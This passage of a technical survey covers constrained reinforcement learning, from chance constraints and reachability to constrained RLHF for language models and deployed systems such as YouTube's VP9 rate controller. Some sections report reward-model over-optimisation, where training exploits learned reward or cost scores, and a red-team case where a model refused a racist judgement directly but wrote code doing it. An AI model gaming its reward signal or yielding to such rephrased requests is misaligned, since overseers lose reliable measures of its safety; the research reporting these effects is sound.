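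The experiments used ε = 0.02 and 30 training runs for each method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has a limited battery; in PointGoal, a robot avoids hazards; and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small frozen grid. For the second half of training, the table gives, in order, the share of episodes above the limit, the share of training runs in which that figure stayed within 2%, and the reward.

| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
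|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| CPO with a charge of 1 | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| PPO, unconstrained | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

Canary was the safest method on average in all three tasks, but in two of them it earned only about 6% of the unconstrained reward. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO, which estimates the tail with a distributional critic, stayed within the threshold in as many runs as Canary and earned more reward.

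Canary's safety also came partly from the looseness of Cantelli's inequality. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, no training run satisfied the Cantelli constraint, so the theorem that a feasible policy is safe did not apply to the resulting policies. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, rather than the required seven, yet the actual violation rate was usually below 2%. These figures are also evidence against the Gaussian assumption. A Gaussian with the same means and variances would have underestimated the violation probability by a factor of about two million in EcoAnt and 30,000 in PointGoal.

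### The remaining budget as part of the state

A limit on every episode has a simpler solution. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ.

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining budget in the units of the next step. Costs are never negative, so once z falls below zero it stays there. From then on, the agent receives a penalty of n per step instead of its reward.

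The sign of z shows whether the current run is over budget, whereas no single-step reward can express an excess in expected cost. The task is now to avoid a set of forbidden states, and a large enough penalty can enforce this. A low cost in one run can't offset an excess in another, so the agent doesn't need to randomise either.

In the two-state example with a budget of 1/4 and γ = 1/2, an agent in L starts with z = 0.25. Moving immediately would cost 1 and take z below zero. If the agent stays, z becomes 0.5 and then 1, and at that point it can move and finish with exactly zero. The best policy therefore waits two steps in L and then moves, in every run. It earns 0.875, compared with 1.0 under the expected-cost constraint, and any penalty n above 0.5 makes it the only optimum. (The agent can afford the move only because discounting shrinks a delayed cost.)

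Piunovskiy had reduced limits of this kind to a standard MDP for known models. Sootla and colleagues adapt the idea to learning by changing only the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it. They prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy whose objective is finite never exceeds the budget and is the best policy with that property. They also show that the optimal values for a finite penalty n approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows, but this does not guarantee that a policy trained with a particular n is safe.

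They trained each algorithm five times and tested every policy on 100 episodes. On a pendulum task, no episode exceeded the budget when PPO, TRPO or SAC had the extra state and penalty, but some episodes did with the Lagrangian methods and CPO. Zero violations in 500 episodes is good evidence, but still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%.

In a double-pendulum task with deterministic dynamics, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO met the constraint on average by keeping costs low from some starting positions and accepting high costs from others. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the state but kept the penalty, the agent became overcautious and left much of its budget unused. Penalties of 10,000 or more also caused extra violations, which they attribute to numerical problems.

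In Safety Gym, a few episodes still exceeded the budget with the method. Episodes regularly exceeded it with the expected-cost methods, but that comparison is not very informative. The budget equalled the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, so an expected-cost constraint gave the agent almost no reason to change its behaviour.

Because z is in the state, a policy trained with random starting budgets can work with any budget in the same range. The method doesn't prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) tries to reduce them by adjusting the starting budget as training goes on, with either a feedback controller or Q-learning.

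Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, show that the same construction can also enforce a chance constraint. They keep the accumulated cost in the state and subtract λC from the reward of every run that exceeds ℓ. Let R* be the best reward without a constraint and R₀ the best reward when every run is within the limit. The optimal penalised policy must do at least as well as the safe one, so its expected penalty is at most R* − R₀. Each violating run incurs a penalty of at least λℓ, and therefore

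P(C > ℓ) ≤ (R* − R₀)/(λℓ).

With R* = 10, R₀ = 7 and ℓ = 5, a λ of 30 keeps the violation probability at or below 2%. This choice of λ guarantees a feasible policy but not the best feasible one. A designer also seldom knows R* and R₀, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may need tuning for each environment.

### Reachability and per-state limits

*Reachability analysis* finds the viable states, from which an agent can avoid failure forever. It starts from a safety margin g(s), which is negative exactly in the failure states. Its safety value is the lowest margin that will occur from s onwards if the agent acts as safely as it can. Without noise, this satisfies

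V(s) = min( g(s), max over actions of V(s′) ).

If a car is 10 metres from a wall and needs 15 metres to stop, its margin (the distance to the wall) is 10, but its safety value is −5. The viable states, or *safe set*, are those with V(s) ≥ 0. Because the equation takes a minimum over time instead of a sum, safe steps cannot make up for an unsafe one. If there are disturbances, the analysis assumes the worst one at each step.

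The result is often used to build a *safety filter*, which overrides the task policy when it is about to leave the safe set. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) objects that the filter intervenes jitterily at the boundary because the task policy keeps trying to cross it. The paper instead trains a single policy on a joint value, roughly the smaller of an action's task value and its safety value. An action that leads out of the safe set has a negative safety value, so its joint value stays negative however much reward it earns. The safety value also caps the joint value of safe actions, so the paper multiplies the safety margin by a large constant to keep the cap from restricting them.

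The tests covered 11 simulated robot tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 300 test episodes each. The method's highest average cost on any task was 0.03 per episode. It earned more reward than a safety filter on ten of the tasks, including Walker2d, where it earned 2,870 compared with 973. PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,963 on Walker2d, at an average cost of 0.25. The cost limit of zero put Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage because it left them no slack.

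For finite problems, Rao and colleagues prove under several assumptions that the policy becomes safe and earns the most reward possible within the safe set. The safety guarantee does not hold with neural networks, as can be seen from the small costs that remain. The method also needs a continuous margin and full knowledge of the state, and a robot with a camera in an unfamiliar building may have neither.

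### The price of strictness and the case for averages

Stricter limits reduce the reward even when an algorithm solves the problem exactly. The delivery robot earns 8.16 with an expected-cost budget of 0.5. If no run may include a rescue, the robot must always recharge when its battery is low, and it earns 6.90. If a full battery could also run flat, even once in a thousand deliveries, the robot could meet that limit only by never delivering. If some risk of a rescue were unavoidable, no policy would be feasible. A chance constraint can still be satisfied in such cases if its threshold is above the unavoidable risk.

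For some costs, only the average matters. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 episodes a day and the cost is electricity. The first policy in the opening example uses 10,000 units a day. The second uses 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so over a month the two bills are nearly the same. Limiting the cost of the worst episodes would reduce reward for no benefit. The same is true of bandwidth if a network operator pays for total traffic. Constraining expected cost also preserves the linear program, stationary optimal policies and the zero duality gap.

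Whether an average is appropriate depends on how the cost is used, not on its units. High use of grid energy in one episode can be offset by low use in another, but a robot with one battery stops when that battery is empty, even if other robots have used little energy. A system may need both kinds of limit, and Jiang and colleagues extend their method to combinations, such as a limit on the expected value of one cost and a limit on the tail of another.

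## Constrained training of language models

Making a chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping harmful answers rare is a constrained problem. Since 2023, researchers have used Lagrangian methods to train language models on it. Other neural networks usually supply the reward and the cost, so the constraint limits a learned estimate of harm. The standard objective also includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. With this term, a fixed Lagrange multiplier can work where it would fail in an ordinary CMDP.

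### Prompts as states and responses as actions

The state is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the policy π(y | x) is the language model. An episode ends after one action, so there is nothing to discount, and J_r and J_c are averages over prompts and responses. (In the code, each action is a *token*, a word or part of a word, but the reward and cost scores arrive only with the last one.)

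Helpfulness has no natural unit, so developers learn a score for it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred response a higher score. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to raise that score, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model π_ref. Adding a cost model c for harm gives the problem

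maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ d,

where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for each quality. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. With a single ranking, each annotator would have to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single combined ranking.

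For each pair of responses, the reward model minimises

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where y₁ is the more helpful response and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The cost model minimises

−log σ( c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂) ) − log σ( s₁ c(x, y₁) ) − log σ( s₂ c(x, y₂) ),

where y₁ is now the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term depends only on differences between scores. On its own it would leave the zero point arbitrary, and a budget would mean nothing. The other two terms make zero the boundary between safe and harmful. Under them, a score of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the response is harmful, and a score of −3 to about 5%.

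Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every response. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the expected cost instead. The policy update is that of PPO-Lagrangian, and the multiplier update is

log λ ← log λ + αλ(J_c − d),

where α is a step size and J_c is a moving average of the cost scores. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small λ slow to recover. With α = 0.04 and an average cost of 2 above the budget, one update raises λ by 8% if it starts at 1, but by only 0.8% if it starts at 0.1.

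The experiment started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and went through three rounds. In each round, Dai and colleagues collected responses from the latest model, had them labelled, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also looked for prompts that made the model misbehave and added them to the training set. The budget was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

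Annotators judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than the starting model's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the starting model on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

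The improvement is large and was measured by human evaluators rather than by the cost model. It is less clear how much of it came from the constraint, because each round also added new labels and harder prompts. *BeaverTails* (2023), the source of the annotation method, reports scores of 85.6% for helpfulness and 82.6% for harmlessness with Safe RLHF, compared with 65.1% and 68.6% for PPO trained on a single combined ranking. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also found a clear advantage for separate labels with a Lagrangian method. Both comparisons change the labels and the algorithm together, so the two effects cannot be separated.

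Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by training on r − λc with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. They call this reward shaping, although the penalty is not potential-based. With weights of 5 or more the model lost helpfulness, and with weights of 0.5 or less it lost harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge.

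### Why a fixed price can be enough

In theory, one well-chosen fixed weight should have done as well. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a detailed answer with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a refusal with a reward and cost of 0. The starting model gives each response half the time, and the budget is 1/4. Without the KL penalty, the best policy switches from always answering to always refusing as λ rises past 1, much as the two-state agent's best policy switched at λ = 2.

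With the penalty, the best policy for a given λ is

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. FOCOPS has the same formula, with the latest policy in place of the starting model. The table uses β = 0.1.

| Price λ | Chance of the detailed answer, no KL penalty | With the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | Every policy ties | 50% |
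| 1.11 | 0% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 12% |

The KL divergence is strictly convex in the policy, so exactly one policy maximises the Lagrangian for each λ. Under Slater's condition the duality gap is zero, and the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ*. Training with the multiplier fixed at λ* therefore gives the constrained optimum, even though that optimum is a stochastic policy. Unlike Ding and colleagues' regularised method, this method does not penalise the multiplier, so the constraint holds exactly.

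The smaller β is, the more precisely the Lagrange multiplier must be set. With β = 0.1, setting it 0.01 too low raises the chance of the detailed answer from 25% to 27%. With β = 0.01, the correct multiplier is 1.011, and the same error raises the chance from 25% to 48%. As β approaches zero, the tie between the answers returns.

Dai and colleagues' comparison therefore doesn't show that every fixed weight is worse than a learned one. The best weight may lie between the seven they tried, and a few epochs of PPO may stop well short of the optimum at any weight. The uniqueness result also concerns all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them.

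### Finding the multiplier before training

The closed form also gives the dual function,

g(λ) = β E_x [ log E_{y∼π_ref} exp( (r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d))/β ) ].

The inner average is over responses from the starting model, so a developer can sample and score those responses once, then minimise g without training the language model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* to find λ* first, then train the model once on the reward r − λ*c. If the developer changes the budget or β, they can compute the new multiplier from the same scores.

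Their constraint requires the trained model's average safety score to exceed the starting model's by a chosen margin. They used the Beaver reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project to score 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and computed the multiplier for eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4. They then fine-tuned the same Alpaca model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on ranked pairs of responses with an ordinary supervised loss. The measured safety gains were close to the predictions, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints.

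Huang and colleagues compared this method with others, including the first-round Safe RLHF model, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety, which supports the theory that a fixed weight on the safety constraint is enough if it is set correctly. However, the method's developers ran the test themselves, and the method also differs from Safe RLHF in using DPO instead of PPO.

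The estimate of λ* depends on the responses sampled from the starting model. The exponential gives most weight to the responses with the highest penalised scores. If only one response in 10,000 is both safe and very helpful, a sample of 128 will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate may be wrong for the model that training finds.

Other methods still update the multiplier during training but make the updates more stable or need less memory and computation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) builds its primal-dual method on DPO to reduce the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends optimistic updates, the idea behind ReLOAD, to language models with several constraints.

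### Constrained GRPO

Many developers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that this division interferes with Lagrange multipliers.

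The obvious way to add a constraint is to compute the weighted sum S = λ_R r − λ_C c for each response and then normalise it, but normalising can cancel the weights. Girgis and colleagues scale λ_R and λ_C to add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.99 for reward and 0.01 for cost, and every response in a group earns the same reward but one violates the constraint. All the variation in S then comes from the cost, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.01, and the violation is penalised as heavily as if the cost had a weight of 1. Similarly, if no response in the group violates the constraint, a reward with a weight of 0.01 has the same effect as one with a weight of 1.

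In general, the effective weight on the normalised cost is λ_C σ_C/σ_S, where σ_C and σ_S are the group's standard deviations of cost and of the weighted sum. Within one prompt, dividing by σ_S scales reward and cost equally, so their relative weight is still correct. Summing the updates over many prompts causes the distortion, because each prompt has its own σ_S, which changes with the multipliers.

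Girgis and colleagues instead normalise the reward and the cost separately, then combine them using the weights λ_R and λ_C. In the example, the violation now has a weight of 0.01, as set by the multiplier. However, this weight now applies per standard deviation of cost rather than per unit. If one response in a group of 16 violates the constraint, its normalised cost is 3.9, but if eight do, each has a normalised cost of 1. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly. The multiplier update still uses the true violation rate, so the multiplier keeps rising until the policy meets the limit.

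The first test of both versions used a small grid world, with limits of 1% on stepping into lava and on running low on battery. Normalising the weighted sum drove both rates almost to zero, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the agent used its budget and learned more steadily.

In a driving benchmark, a vision-language model had to avoid collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction at least 99% of the time. With the weighted sum, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model kept improving its progress along the route and never reached the 99% target. Separate normalisation raised the overall driving score from 0.743 to 0.774 on real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on harder synthetic ones. PPO-Lagrangian scored lower on the real scenes (0.737) but higher on the synthetic ones (0.536). With separate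 normalisation, the model still stayed in the drivable area in only 92.8% of the real test scenes.

The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers. The constraints required a minimum rate of correct answers, and valid formatting and whole-number answers 99% of the time. Each cell in the table gives the share of correct test answers, then the average length in tokens.

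| Model size (parameters) | Required share correct | Separate normalisation | Normalised weighted sum | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2%, 293 | 64.0%, 247 | 60.4%, 347 |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2%, 350 | 75.1%, 335 | 64.2%, 753 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7%, 257 | 73.1%, 120 | 89.1%, 328 |

Separate normalisation gave more correct answers than the weighted sum at every size, although PPO-Lagrangian was slightly ahead at the largest. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met the correctness requirement on the training problems. None met it on the test problems, where the separately normalised models fell short by 4 to 10 percentage points.

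### Other constraints and what developers report

A limit on average response length is natural because an operator pays for the total number of tokens. The GSM8K experiment instead minimises length subject to a constraint on correctness, which makes sense if the operator knows how accurate the answers must be but not how long they need to be.

Constraints can also set whose instructions take priority. *HIPO* (2026) maximises the score for serving the user, subject to a minimum average score for following the *system prompt*, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot. It learns the multiplier and adds the advantages for the two scores, again estimated from a group of sampled responses.

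Some recent methods are framed as constrained optimisation but do not learn a multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the budget. P3O uses the same penalty on the excess. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a full Lagrangian for GRPO but keeps its multipliers fixed. Its budgets then appear only in a constant, so changing them would not affect the trained model.

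*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the Safe RLHF objective and a Beaver cost model as a test case, with a language model of only 70 million parameters. These research models are far smaller than leading commercial chatbots, and it is unclear whether the results would carry over to the larger models.

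The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes checks on format, length and diversity, and 0 if it fails any of them. The report calls this a conjunction of hard constraints, but the method has no budget or multiplier, and the trained model can still fail the checks some of the time. Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, as an example of training that requires adjusting the weights by hand. Girgis and colleagues similarly say that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training on written principles, usually combines helpfulness and harmlessness in a single reward.

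An all-or-nothing reward can also be hard to learn from. In the driving experiment, training on a score that dropped to zero after any serious violation made the model slightly worse, lowering its result on real scenes from 0.651 to 0.612. If every response in a group fails, they all receive zero, and GRPO learns nothing from that prompt.

### Constraining the reward score

The reward model only estimates what people want, and training can exploit its errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, called *over-optimisation*, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality improves for a while and then often declines. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes this to uncertainty about the reward and to the language model producing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

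Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues treated reward model overoptimization as a constrained problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). They looked for the reward model score at which true quality stops improving, which they call a proxy point, and trained the language model to reach that score without trying to exceed it. When several reward models each measure one aspect of quality, each has its own threshold and multiplier.

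*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives a version with a single reward model. It keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model, subject to the constraint that the average reward score reaches the proxy point. The objective discourages higher scores because they would require moving further from the starting model. To find the proxy point, the paper first trains models without a KL penalty and compares their scores with those of a more trusted "gold" reward model. The method therefore needs a better measure of quality than the reward model it trains against, at least until the proxy point is found.

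### What the budget covers

Training can over-optimise a cost model too, by finding responses that the model scores as safe but people would call harmful. A budget gives some protection, since λ falls once the average score is low enough, but it does not correct the cost model's mistakes. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model's classification of responses as safe or harmful was wrong for about 15% of test responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the constraint violation caused by errors in the safety model is at most a constant times the size of those errors. However, they measure the errors on responses from the starting model, and training is meant to change the responses.

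Even with a perfect cost model, a budget on the average score does not limit how often harm occurs. Safe RLHF's scores can be negative, so very safe responses offset harmful ones. If 80% of responses score −5 and 20% score +5, the average is −3, which meets the strictest budget Dai and colleagues used even though a fifth of the responses are clearly harmful. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by scoring a violation as 1 and anything else as 0, which makes the budget a limit on the violation rate, but a mild insult then counts as much as instructions for a weapon.

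The constraint also averages harm over prompts, so an optimal policy uses its budget where harm brings the most reward. That may be on dangerous requests where a detailed answer scores much higher for helpfulness than a refusal. Adding harmless prompts to the training set loosens the constraint further. If a tenth of the prompts are dangerous and their responses score +5 for harm, while the rest score −5, the average is −4. Dai and colleagues changed the mix of prompts in every round, so a budget of −3 was a slightly different constraint in the second round than in the third.

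*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists two alternatives to constraining the average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) addresses estimation error by requiring high statistical confidence that the model is safe. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, since an average can hide high ones. A constraint on a learned score still depends on that score being accurate.

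Some users also look for prompts that the training set missed. When Dai and colleagues attacked the first-round Safe RLHF model, it refused to judge people by race if asked directly, but could write a Python program that did. They added such prompts to later rounds, and the final model refused that request. However, they trained only on single-turn conversations, so their constraint does not cover a harmful answer that a user draws out over several messages. They recommend additional checks on prompts and responses when the model is in use.

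## Constrained policies in deployed systems

Developers have used constrained formulations in YouTube's video encoder, a short-video app, online advertising and several walking robots. These cases are good evidence that a policy trained under constraints can work outside simulation. They are weaker evidence that it stays within its limits there, because most of the evidence comes from the developers themselves, and few of them say how often the system exceeded its limits. The limits mostly concern bandwidth, spending or strain on motors, not harm to people.

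*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that a report on a production system should document what the learned policy controlled, how it reached production, which guardrails and fallbacks the operator used, and how the operator measured the effects. It also finds that operators usually let reinforcement learning control only a narrow part of an existing system. For example, the policy in YouTube's encoder chooses one number per frame.

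### Video encoding: the VP9 rate controller

VP9 is a video compression format that YouTube uses widely. For each frame, the encoder needs a *quantisation parameter*, a whole number from 0 to 255. A lower number preserves more detail but uses more bits. The rate controller picks these numbers and has to plan ahead. If a video starts with a person talking and ends with sports highlights, bits used early are not available for the later frames that need them most.

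Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) formulate rate control as a CMDP in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*. The reward is the finished video's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of quality that is higher the more closely the compressed frames match the originals. The cost is the bitrate, and the budget is a target that the user sets, between 256 and 768 kilobits per second in their tests. Reward and cost both arrive after the last frame, without discounting. The learning algorithm is MuZero, which DeepMind developed to master games such as chess and Go by planning with a learned model.

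The target applies to each video separately, so using few bits on a simple video cannot offset using too many on a complex one. A single Lagrange multiplier is awkward here because it penalises each bit equally in every video, while the quality gained from an extra bit varies between videos and targets. Mandhane and colleagues therefore replace the multiplier with *self-competition*, in which the agent tries to beat its own past results.

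For each training video and target, the system stores moving averages of the quality and of the overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. Each new attempt then scores +1 or −1:

- If the stored average and the new attempt are both within the target, the new attempt scores +1 for higher quality.
- Otherwise, it scores +1 for a smaller excess over the target.

Suppose the target is 512 and past attempts averaged 500. A new attempt at 510 scores +1 if its quality is higher than the past average. An attempt at 515 scores −1 regardless of its quality, because it exceeds the target. The agent learns to prioritise meeting the target over improving quality, and the designer never has to choose a weight for trading one off against the other. However, the agent must encode every training video several times at each target, so computation grows with the size of the training set.

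The offline test used 3,062 five-second clips at nine targets each. The table compares two versions of the controller with libvpx, the standard open-source VP9 encoder, and with a MuZero agent that used a Lagrange multiplier. The augmented version also rewards the agent for saving bits when it cannot improve quality.

| Controller | Change in bitrate at equal PSNR | Over the target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of the target |
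|---|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | – | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Self-competition | −4.7% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
| Self-competition, augmented | −6.3% | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier | +256% | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |

Self-competition saved bits compared with libvpx and exceeded the target much less often, although it still exceeded it in about a fifth of cases. The savings shrink to 0.5% and 1.9% when quality is measured by VMAF, which is designed to reflect what viewers perceive.

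The agent with a multiplier went over the target by more than 5% in a quarter of cases and stayed under it by more than 5% in nearly all the rest, much as the two-state agent jumped between extremes. This result comes from only one agent, and Mandhane and colleagues needed several rounds of tuning to get it to train stably. A method that learned a different multiplier for each kind of video might do better.

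There is less evidence from live use. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that the controller reduced bitrate by an average of 4% after it launched on part of YouTube's traffic. *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022) reports a claim by Zhernov, one of the developers, that the controller was in use on most but not all YouTube videos. DeepMind's announcement gives no overshoot rate for live traffic, so the evidence that the controller keeps to its target comes from the offline test.

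Kahn also describes a failure that a bitrate limit could not have prevented. In slideshow videos, the controller often gave more bits to the transitions than to the slides viewers care about, because the transitions contain more movement. Such an encoding can meet its bitrate target exactly and still divide the bits badly. YouTube's engineers fixed the problem with hard-coded rules for slideshow videos.

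### Recommendation at Kuaishou

Kuaishou runs a short-video app and mainly tries to increase watch time, but it also wants users to share, download and comment. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) models each session as an episode of a CMDP. The reward is watch time, and each constraint sets a minimum expected total for one of these other responses. The action is a vector describing the user's predicted tastes, which an existing ranking system uses to pick the next video.

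Every video view produces a watch time, but a user may view dozens of videos without commenting on any. A single critic trained on the weighted sum of these responses therefore learns mostly about watch time. In an offline test on public data from a video app, RCPO, which uses such a critic, had a 28% higher rate of users marking videos as hated than a policy that imitated the data. With a separate critic for each response, RCPO's rate was 8% lower than the imitating policy's.

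The two-stage method, TSCAC, also avoids searching for multipliers. It first trains a policy to maximise interactions alone. It then trains the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the first policy in KL divergence. With one interaction policy π_int and weight λ, the best main policy is proportional to

π_int(a | s) exp( A(s, a)/λ ),

where A is the advantage for watch time. This has the same form as the best policy in language-model training with a KL penalty, and the interaction policy takes the place of the starting model.

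However, this update does not include the original minimums. Cai and colleagues set λ by hand and use the same value for every constraint. Staying close to a policy that produces many interactions should keep interactions high, but the algorithm never compares the total with a required level or corrects a shortfall. In the offline tests, strengthening the constraint by raising λ beyond 0.0001 lowered not only watch time but also interactions, which the constraint was meant to protect.

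For the live test, Cai and colleagues randomly assigned users to the algorithms, trained the models for a couple of days, then froze them and measured the results within one day. The table gives changes relative to the platform's existing ranking model.

| Algorithm | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| First stage only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
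| Both stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The full method increased watch time the most and kept most of the gain in shares and downloads. Comments fell under every algorithm, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a natural trade-off with watch time. They regard changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as statistically significant, so the 0.619% fall in comments may be noise. They give no minimum for comments in their description of the live test, but if the aim was to keep comments at least at their previous level, the test does not show that the policy did so.

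The comparison with RCPO is also hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues at one point describe RCPO as maximising a Lagrangian with multipliers set in advance, but the original algorithm learns its multiplier. If their version kept the multiplier fixed, a better value might have prevented the loss of comments and shares. Cai and colleagues report that the platform has since fully launched the two-stage method.

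### Advertising budgets

Online advertising has more recent live tests, and its constraints are easier to state. An advertiser sets a total budget and often a target for the average cost per sale or other action. An automated bidder then bids to get as much value as possible within both limits. The platform can easily enforce the budget by stopping bids when the money runs out, but the cost per action is harder to control because it depends on what users do after they see the advertisement.

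*PRO-Bid* (2026) reports a seven-day test on a large e-commerce platform, in which the bidder's compliance with its constraints improved by 6.18% over a production system that already used reinforcement learning. The improvement alone does not show the level of compliance, because a rise from 50% to 53% and a rise from 94% to nearly 100% are both relative gains of about 6%.

*HOBA* (2026) uses a more informative measure, the share of campaigns whose actual cost per action stays within the advertiser's target. The measure weights campaigns by spending, so a small advertiser's missed target lowers the score less. The test expanded from 1,247 campaigns to 4,982. In the larger phase, campaigns spent 97.8% of their budgets, compared with 94.2% under a baseline that the platform had refined for more than three years. The platform counts using up the budget as a success, although in safety applications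 it is usually better to stay below a limit on harm than to reach it.

Other operators keep the existing bidding controller and use reinforcement learning only to tune its parameters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes such a system at Meta, which uses neural networks only during training and deploys only the tuned controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) reports a seven-day live test of a similar approach, in which cost per click fell by 0.90% and clicks rose by 0.81% for high-budget campaigns. This arrangement limits what the learned policy can do wrong, since it can only adjust a controller that engineers already understand.

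### Legged robots

Walking robots provide the best measurements of constraint violations outside simulation, because their joint sensors record angle, speed and torque directly. Engineers usually train the policy in simulation with a reward made of ten or more weighted terms, some for the task and others to protect the hardware. They can replace the protective terms with constraints whose limits come from the motor's specifications.

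Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, kept three reward terms, for following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They added 11 constraints, including limits on joint angles, joint speeds, torques and contact between the body and the ground. For the joint limits, the cost at each step is the fraction of joints outside the allowed range, and the budget for the average cost is 0.025.

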